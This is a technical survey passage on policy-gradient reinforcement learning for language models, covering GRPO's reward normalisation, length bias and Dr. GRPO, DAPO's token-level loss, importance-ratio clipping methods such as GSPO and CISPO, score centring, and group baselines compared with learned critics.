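*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives these values and shows how the emphasis shifts with the policy's success rate. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, a correct response has an advantage of 4.36 and a wrong one −0.23. At a success rate of 95%, a correct response has an advantage of 0.23 and a wrong one −4.36, so each rare failure has more weight in the update than each success.

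The expected gradient for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The divisor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it comes out of the expectation and leaves the ordinary REINFORCE gradient of $p$. Dividing that gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, concluded that GRPO approximately maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts. REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ whatever baseline it uses, so normalisation changes the objective and is not purely a variance-reduction technique.

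GRPO weights an improvement in the success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p=0.05$. Raising the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 10% therefore adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% on another prompt adds only 0.10. The weight is also about 4.6 at $p=0.95$, so GRPO favours prompts the model almost always solves as much as those it almost always fails.

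Davis and Recht analysed other recipes in the same way. If a program averages the scores of only the correct responses and skips groups that have none, the objective is close to $\log p$. If it divides the advantage by the variance instead of the standard deviation, the objective is close to the log-odds of success. The table gives the weight on an improvement in $p$ when groups are large.

| Method | Objective per prompt | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
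|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average over correct responses | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Division by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |

All four objectives increase with $p$, so they rank policies the same way on any single prompt, and a policy that answered every prompt correctly would maximise each of them. The choice between them matters only when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another, or when training stops before the policy answers every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of the alternatives to plain $p$. They compared the decision to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which give similar classifiers when there is enough data, and expected the best option to vary by task.

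If the loss includes a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Mroueh studied an idealised GRPO without clipping, in which each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages. The log-odds of success then exceed the reference model's by $1/\big(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$, where $p$ is the success rate from the previous round. (A small constant in the denominator keeps this finite.) Without the division, the log-odds would rise by $1/\beta$ on every prompt. Dividing is therefore equivalent to halving $\beta$ at $p=0.5$ and cutting it to about a fifth at $p=0.05$.

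### What small groups do

Groups often contain only 8 or 16 responses. At $p=0.05$, all 16 responses are wrong with probability $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%. Every advantage in such a group is zero, with or without the division, so nearly half the groups sampled for this prompt produce no gradient. These zero-gradient groups keep the average weight below 4.6.

Davis and Recht's analysis gives the exact weight for a group of any size. Leaving out the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation, it is

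$$w_G(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{G-1-s}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the number of correct responses among the other $G-1$. The first square root is a response's advantage if it is correct, and the second is the size of its negative advantage if it is wrong. The weight is the average difference in advantage between a correct response and a wrong one.

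For $G=16$, the formula gives a weight of 3.3 at $p=0.05$ and 1.9 at $p=0.5$. The hard prompt has 1.7 times the weight of the medium one, compared with 2.3 times in a very large group. The weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 responses, whereas $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

The range is narrower still in groups of eight. A group with mixed results has between one and seven correct responses, so its standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. As Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, dividing by the standard deviation can then change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

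### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

The second division is by response length. GRPO multiplies the score of each token by $A_i/|y_i|$, the response's advantage divided by its number of tokens, so the policy learns to maximise the advantage per token. This favours short correct responses, because a positive advantage counts for more when the divisor is small, and long wrong ones, because extra length reduces the penalty on each token. The policy can therefore gain by making its wrong answers longer without getting more of them right. Subtracting a baseline $b$ also no longer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the subtracted term becomes $b/|y_i|$, which depends on the response.

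In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it explains part of the growth in response length that many developers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, some of which predate GRPO. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every training sequence has the same length, so the divisor is constant.

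Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") corrects this by removing the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its implementation instead divides the sum over tokens by a fixed number, such as the maximum response length. Apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, the result is RLOO with PPO's clipping.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing with GRPO after the reward began to improve more slowly, but levelled off with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. A Llama-3.2-3B model with additional mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiment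 does not isolate the effect of either.

The paper's best-known figure is 43.3% on AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached after 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs. The model's average over the five tests rose from 26.5% to 51.4%. There was no matching GRPO run for this model, so we can tell from these results that the corrected method works, but not how much the correction contributed.

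An appendix to the same paper gives some reason to doubt that length bias contributed much to R1-Zero's long responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The base model's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. For R1-Zero the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, although the bias should have made wrong answers grow faster. The comparison is not conclusive, because R1-Zero solves harder questions than the base model, and these need longer answers.

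### DAPO's token-level loss

The developers of *DAPO* changed the treatment of length for a related reason. They noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO penalised too weakly. They also worried that the policy learned too little from good long solutions. Their token-level loss adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens:

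$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})A_i\big).$$

The next table applies GRPO's loss and the token-level loss to a group with one correct response. The last two columns show the number that multiplies each token's score, in thousandths.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | GRPO | Token-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
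| Wrong | 100 | −0.58 | −1.44 | −0.29 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

GRPO discourages each token of the shortest wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the longest. The token-level loss and Dr. GRPO both treat all tokens of wrong answers alike. For a single group, the first gradient steps of DAPO and Dr. GRPO have the same direction, because each method applies a single divisor to every token in the group. The two methods weight questions differently. DAPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, and under its formula each token also counts for less if the question's responses are long. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on many open base models, also uses a token-level loss and divides by the group's standard deviation.

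DAPO's developers added their changes one after another to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, with these results on AIME 2024:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving responses that hit the length limit out of the loss | 36% |
| + a wider upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The token-level loss added one point, though the developers also credited it with more stable training and healthier growth in response length. The two measures for overlong responses together added nine points. GRPO had counted every response that hit the length limit as a failure, even when the reasoning was sound. The gradual penalty instead starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480.

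Later experiments suggest that the best way to average depends on the starting model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses on Qwen3-8B. The base version, which had only been pretrained, learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the token-level loss, especially on hard problems. For the post-trained version, GRPO's average over each response did better in most settings. They suggested that a model with stable reasoning does not need equal weights for all tokens. A model that seldom produces long gibberish would also be less affected by GRPO's weak penalty on it.

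### Dynamic sampling

The largest gain in DAPO's table came from replacing groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. This reduces gradient noise without altering the objective. Those groups contribute zero gradient, so if the program draws questions at random, replacing them with groups of mixed results makes the expected gradient larger without changing its direction.

The cost is extra generation. The program has to produce, on average,

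$$\frac{1}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

groups for each one it can use. With 16 responses per group this is 1.8 at a success rate of 5% and 6.7 at 1%. DAPO's developers reported that total training time hardly changed. Generation usually has to wait for the few longest responses anyway, so extra groups add little delay, and the policy needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. That reasoning applies less well to training systems that don't wait for the slowest response.

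Ge and colleagues avoid much of this waste by predicting which prompts will be useful. Their method, IS-GRPO, keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards and samples prompts in proportion to it, so it rarely draws a prompt that the policy always solves or always fails. Like GRPO, it divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. A prompt with half the standard deviation is sampled half as often but gets twice the weight when sampled, so the two effects cancel. Apart from errors in the estimates, IS-GRPO maximises the plain success rate.

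### Normalising over the batch

A program can also subtract each group's own mean but divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, as the later variant of REINFORCE++ does. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the division changes the size of the update without favouring hard or easy prompts. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant change of scale, so dividing by the batch's standard deviation is similar in practice to not dividing at all. The results differ somewhat because that standard deviation changes as the policy improves.

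*Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral, compares dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing. It reports no significant difference in test scores or in the growth of response length. Mistral chose the minibatch version to avoid giving extra weight to easy and hard questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the group's. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses to each problem, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems.

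In another test, they removed the division altogether. This made training more stable on easy problems, where the policy soon answered almost everything correctly and the divisor would have become very small. It made little difference on hard problems. The authors cite this as evidence against GRPO's division, but the runs they compared against had divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The instability on easy problems therefore came from a growing scale shared by all prompts, not from extra weight on easy and hard prompts.

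### Whether to keep the division

One reason to keep dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it gives more weight to hard prompts, where there is most to gain. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) has the same aim and combines amplified advantages on hard prompts with dynamic sampling. A second reason is that the division puts different rewards on the same scale. Without it, a task scored from 0 to 100 would dominate the gradient in a training mixture with a task scored from 0 to 1. Using a single divisor for the batch does not solve this, though developers can rescale the rewards by hand.

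Ge and colleagues give a third reason, which concerns step size. If the policy's success rate $p$ on a prompt is a sigmoid function of one parameter, its gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0475 at $p=0.05$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these values to 0.5 and 0.22, so the gradient at $p=0.5$ is 2.3 times as large as the other instead of 5.3 times.

Ge and colleagues argue that longer steps are safe on prompts with a low reward variance. They prove for a simplified policy that the curvature of the success rate, or how quickly its gradient changes, is at most a constant times that variance. This is only an upper limit. A sigmoid, for example, has zero curvature at $p=0.5$, where the variance is largest. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation gives a better convergence guarantee when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. That proof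 assumes exact gradients, one correct response per question, and no interference between questions. In their training runs, the gradients of different questions were almost unrelated at first but became increasingly related.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B three times with each method on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using groups of eight. The table shows the final accuracy, including on MATH questions that were not in the training data.

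| Divisor | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All runs used the learning rate that worked best for the undivided version, which makes the result more convincing. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that produced any gradient had similar success rates. Their performance diverged later, as some prompts became much easier than others.

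Results on a larger model were mixed. When Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about six points higher than not dividing on a separate competition test, but this was one run on a small test. They also ran each method three times on a set that included easy questions, 68% of which the model could solve from the start. Accuracy on the training questions was 85.9% with the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch's and 86.1% with none, and results varied by about 0.6 points between runs. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, but because it maximises the plain success rate, its small lead is evidence for choosing prompts well, not for the arcsine objective.

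The main argument against dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to prompts with rare successes or rare failures, which are not always the most informative. If a checker accepts 15 correct answers in a group of 16 but rejects another correct one because of unusual formatting, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −3.9, and the update pushes the policy strongly away from it. A lucky guess that is the only success in 16 attempts at a hard problem gets +3.9. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that without the division, the advantages for a prompt shrink along with the standard deviation of its rewards. They describe this as a natural curriculum, since the largest updates come from prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. Dividing by the standard deviation partly undoes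 this effect.

For pass-or-fail rewards and small groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards probably matters little. Among groups with both passes and failures, it changes the relative weight of any two by at most a factor of about 1.5 with eight responses and about 2 with sixteen. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this helps, and developers are divided too.

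With continuous rewards the effect can be far larger. If half the responses in a group score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had succeeded. Wei, Pu and colleagues (*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, 2026) encountered this problem in simulated control tasks, where the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude. They dropped the division by the standard deviation for their main results on those tasks, but kept it when they trained language models.

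## Stale samples, importance ratios and clipping

The proofs that group baselines are unbiased assume that the policy being trained produced the responses. Large training runs rarely meet this condition, often because they take several gradient steps on each batch. *DAPO*'s training, like R1-Zero's, took 16 steps on each batch of 8,192 responses, so all but the first step used samples from an outdated policy.

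Asynchronous generation adds to the staleness. If every training step waits for the slowest response, much of the hardware sits idle. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some programming tasks for agents finish in minutes while others take hours or days. Idle hardware is expensive because reinforcement learning now generally takes more computation than pretraining, according to Lambert, and much of it goes into generating responses. Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team's report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes a system that pauses unfinished responses and resumes them with the updated policy. This made each training step about 1.5 times as fast, but different parts of one response can come from different policies.

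A third cause, training–inference mismatch, remains even when the parameters are up to date. Generation and training give the same token slightly different probabilities, as Hugging Face found with RLOO. Developers usually run the two in separate programs. Computers round after each operation, so doing the same operations in a different order can change the result. In Marek and Ryabinin's example, which uses a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The mismatch tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a small difference can change which ones process it. Developers can make the two programs match exactly, but this slows generation.

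### Response-level ratios

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy, the one that actually generated the responses. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by reweighting each response:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $\mu$, which is valid if $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi_\theta$ can. The weight $w(y)$ is the importance ratio of the whole response, and it equals the product of its token ratios:

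$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, but multiplying the token ratios makes it useless for long responses. A 10,000-token response would have a weight of about 22,000 if every ratio were 1.001, and about 0.000045 if every ratio were 0.999.

Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1, but they only partly cancel when multiplied together. The next table assumes independent token ratios whose logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, similar to the spread in Hugging Face's example. The last column estimates how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as 1,000 weighted ones.

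| Tokens | Median weight | Range of 95% of weights | Effective number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.33 to 2.4 | 779 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.013 to 6.4 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 0.0000000002 to 0.07 | Fewer than 1 |

The average weight is exactly 1 in every row. At 10,000 tokens, however, the one in 2,500 responses with the largest weights account for about 95% of that average, and fewer than one in 3 million account for half of it.

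### What token-level ratios optimise

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token's score by its own ratio only. Without clipping, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

To see what this maximises, fix a prefix $h$, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Let $Q^\mu(h,v)$ be the expected reward if the next token is $v$ and the sampling policy writes the rest. The contribution of the next token is then

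$$\sum_v\mu(v\mid h)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid h)}{\mu(v\mid h)}\,Q^\mu(h,v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\,Q^\mu(h,v).$$

The token-level update therefore improves each token separately, assuming that the sampling policy generates all the tokens before and after it.

Suppose a two-token response earns a reward of 1 only if both tokens are A, and the policy chooses A with probability $p$ each time. The expected reward is $p^2$, with derivative $2p$. If the responses were sampled at $p=0.1$, the token-level objective is $0.1p+0.1p=0.2p$, with derivative 0.2. The two derivatives agree at $p=0.1$. Once training has raised $p$ to 0.5, the true derivative is 1.0, but the token-level derivative is still 0.2.

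The approximation is good while the two policies are close. Han and Hu point out that even when it holds, it only guarantees improvement over the sampling policy. If low-precision generation has made the sampling policy worse than the policy being trained, an update can produce a policy that is better than the sampling policy but worse than the one being trained.

### How the methods treat an outlying token

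Token ratios are usually close to 1, but a few are extreme. The table shows the weight each method gives to a token with an extreme ratio, meaning the number that multiplies the token's advantage and score.

| Method | Ratio 6, positive advantage | Ratio 6, negative advantage | Ratio 0.1, positive advantage | Ratio 0.1, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO, DAPO | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |
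| GRPO as used for R1 (ε = 10) | 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GSPO | 0, whole response | 1 | 1 | 0, whole response |
| CISPO with a cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| IcePop's mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GSPO row assumes a 1,000-token response in which no other token's probability has changed. In the IcePop row, the ratio compares the probabilities that the training and generation programs compute with the same parameters.

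*DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, so its clipping differs from GRPO's only for tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 1.28. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a far looser setting, $\varepsilon=10$, which puts the upper limit at 11 and the lower at −9. No ratio can reach the lower limit, so clipping never affects a token with a negative advantage. The paper explains that a lower $\varepsilon$ cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable, but it gives no measurements for other values.

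Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, moved clipping from the token to the response. Their method, GSPO, was developed for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y)=w(y)^{1/|y|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\rho_t\Big).$$

Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the permitted range is very narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 6 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s=1.0018$, which is enough to exclude the whole response if its advantage is positive. All tokens in a response within the range get the same weight, almost exactly 1.

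Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four gradient steps per batch. After a single step, about 10% of the experts that processed a given response had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate wildly. GRPO trained properly only when the program recorded and reused the old choice of experts. GSPO did not need this, and it reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of computation, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens.

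*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that token ratios misuse importance sampling, because only one token is drawn from each next-token distribution. That objection is too strong, since a single-sample estimate can be noisy and still correct on average. GSPO's ratio isn't a correct importance weight either, because it raises the sequence ratio to the power $1/|y|$. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training runs of the same model using GSPO-style clipping with and without the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from excluding responses that have drifted too far, and hardly at all from reweighting the rest.

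CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps every token. It caps the ratio and treats the capped value as a constant:

$$\min(\rho_t,c)\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

When a token's importance ratio passes the limit, CISPO caps the weight on its gradient, whereas PPO drops the gradient. Statisticians call this capping truncated importance sampling. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. MiniMax still used CISPO a year later, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

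A fixed cap is the same for every token, however confident the policy was. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the policy's confidence in the token increases. This cap distorts the weights of low-confidence tokens less, and it had the highest average score over five mathematics tests on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

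IcePop, from *Every Step Evolves*, handles mismatch separately from staleness. For each token, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the training and generation programs compute with the same old parameters. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 5, IcePop uses it to weight the token; otherwise it drops the token. PPO's clipping then handles the change from the old parameters to the new ones. In a test on a smaller, 16.8-billion-parameter model, IcePop's final score on AIME 2025 was about 6% higher, in relative terms, than that of truncated importance sampling. On Ring-1T, IcePop kept gradients and mismatch under control, while both grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO.

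### Clipping and loss of entropy

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce it, because the policy mostly samples, and so mostly reinforces, tokens that are already likely. If entropy falls too far, the responses in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in initial runs with both PPO and GRPO.

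They traced part of the problem to the upper clipping limit, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. In their runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

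The effect of raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 compounds over batches. If a token's probability rose to the limit with every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% at a limit of 1.2, 16 at 1.28 and only 2 at R1's limit of 11. These figures are rough, since updates to other tokens can move a probability past the limit. The developers did not loosen the lower limit because doing so would let training push some tokens' probabilities to almost zero.

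With the higher limit, entropy stayed higher and responses were more varied, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by only two points. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that the higher limit slowed the loss of entropy. An entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target had the same effect, though the target needed careful tuning.

MiniMax found DAPO's remedy too weak for its model. Words such as "Wait" and "However", which often begin a correction or a new approach, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping removed them from the other 15 steps. MiniMax therefore kept every token in CISPO.

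Clipping can have other side effects, and some researchers attribute gains from training with random rewards to it. In mixture-of-experts training, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that tighter token-level clipping was associated with faster growth in training–inference mismatch, but found no such pattern for response-level clipping.

### Why truncated ratios bias a group baseline

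The proof that a baseline adds no bias relies on the average score being zero. In October 2026, Han and Hu worked out when this stops being true for off-policy samples.

Consider one token with two options. The sampling policy chooses A with probability 0.1, and the policy being trained now chooses it with probability 0.4. With a sigmoid parameter, the score is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. The importance ratios are 4 for A and 2/3 for B. With exact ratios, the average weighted score is still zero:

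$$0.1\times4\times0.6+0.9\times\tfrac23\times(-0.4)=0.24-0.24=0.$$

If the program caps ratios at 2, the first term falls to 0.12 and the average becomes −0.12. A constant reward of 1 would then make A less probable, even though it contains no information about which token is better. Without weights, the average is −0.30. In both cases the policy moves back towards the sampling policy, an effect Marek and Ryabinin call drift.

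Subtracting the group mean cures the problem if the program truncates the ratio of the whole response. Let $Y_i$ be the weighted score of response $i$ and $c$ its average under the sampling policy. The deviations $R_i-\bar R$ add up to zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,Y_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)(Y_i-c).$$

The average score $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt, and the group baseline removes it automatically.

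With token ratios, the average score depends on the prefix. Writing $f(\rho)$ for the truncated ratio, it is

$$\bar s(h)=\sum_v\mu(v\mid h)\,f(\rho_v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h).$$

Two responses to the same prompt pass through different prefixes, so the sum of these averages over a response is no longer a shared constant. Han and Hu show that the group baseline leaves an extra term in the expected update, equal to

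$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar s(h_t)\Big).$$

The term is zero with exact ratios but generally not with truncated, masked or clipped ones.

To continue the example, suppose the choice between A and B does not affect the reward, so the correct update is always zero. The choice comes up after two equally common prefixes, a promising one after which 80% of responses succeed and a poor one after which 20% do. With a group mean of about 0.5, the average advantage is 0.3 after the promising prefix and −0.3 after the poor one. Multiplying by the average score of −0.12 gives updates of −0.036 and 0.036. The policy therefore learns to avoid A after one prefix and to prefer it after the other. More samples do not remove this error, because it is a bias.

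Score centring removes it by subtracting the average from each token's weighted score:

$$\big(R_i-\bar R\big)\sum_t\Big[f(\rho_{i,t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})-\bar s(h_{i,t})\Big].$$

The bracket now averages zero after every prefix, so both updates in the example become zero. Any constant baseline is then unbiased, even with a single response per prompt, though a poorly chosen one still adds noise. A perfect critic would have the same effect on the average update, because its baseline would be 0.8 after the first prefix and 0.2 after the second.

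The correction is only partial, because the truncated weights still distort the comparison between tokens that do affect the reward, and the prefixes and continuations still come from the sampling policy.

### Score centring in practice

Marek and Ryabinin introduced score centring in September 2026, before Han and Hu's analysis. They argue that drift explains why reinforcement learning can collapse over tiny numerical differences, although supervised fine-tuning on another model's text does not. In fine-tuning, the source of the text stays fixed, so the model settles close to it. In reinforcement learning, the sampling policy is a slightly distorted copy of the policy being trained. Training moves the policy towards the copy, and the program then makes a new copy with the same distortion, so the error builds up.

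The average score requires the sampling policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Storing them for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the policy being trained. This approximation performed as well as the exact calculation and added less than 1% to the running time.

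They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics while generating responses at reduced numerical precision. With a mild reduction, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With an intermediate reduction, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With the most severe reduction, score centring reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method, including PPO's and DAPO's clipping and GSPO, less than 5%.

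The mismatch in the severe test was much larger than developers would normally accept, and responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin chose these conditions to stand in for long runs with a milder mismatch, which they lacked the resources to repeat. The results at the intermediate level suggest that a simple cap on the ratio is often enough. But *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncating or masking ratios sometimes only postponed a collapse, and it recommends adjusting the learning rate as well.

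Staleness is a harder case for score centring. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampling policy only every 64 steps, centring worked best with truncated or masked ratios. PPO and DAPO, which had collapsed under reduced precision, did not collapse in this test. Clipping was designed for ratios that change because the policy has been updated, and rounding errors change them in a different pattern.

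Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, found that centring can still fail when the policy moves far from the sampling policy, especially in agent tasks. In these tasks, a different action changes later observations and options, so rewards that followed the old policy's actions become a poor guide to the new policy's actions. They added a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampling policy, rather than to a fixed reference model as in RLHF. Combining the penalty with truncated ratios gave the best results on all six of their agent tasks. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, the combination scored 14.3% higher than centring without the penalty.

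## Group baselines compared with learned critics

A group baseline estimates how well the policy will do on a prompt before any of the response is written. A critic makes a new prediction after every token, so it can account for how the response is going. But its predictions can be wrong, and training it takes memory and computation. Most open recipes dropped the critic after DeepSeek-R1. By 2026 several teams that train agents had gone back to it, because a single attempt at an agent task can run to hundreds of turns, and repeating it takes a lot of computation.

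### What a group baseline leaves out

As Mishra and colleagues point out, a group baseline shows which responses were better than others but not which parts made them better, because every token in a response gets the same advantage.

Suppose an agent has to find a document and then answer a question about it. The search succeeds half the time. The agent answers correctly 90% of the time after a successful search and 10% of the time after a failed one. It therefore answers correctly 50% of the time overall, so the baseline in a large group is about 0.5. A correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.5 whether the search succeeded or failed. A perfect critic would predict 0.9 after a successful search and 0.1 after a failed one, so a correct answer would get an advantage of 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

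The group baseline also makes the gradient noisier. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the extra variance from using a baseline $b$ at one step, compared with the best possible baseline $b^*$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_t\rVert^2\mid h_t\big]\,\big(b-b^*(h_t)\big)^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that came before the action, and $s_t$ is the score of that action. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, $b^*$ is the success rate from that point on. After the failed search, the squared difference between the baseline and $b^*$ is $(0.5-0.1)^2=0.16$ with the group baseline and $0.1^2=0.01$ with no baseline. The group baseline still helps overall, because after a successful search the squared difference is 0.16 with it and 0.81 without it.

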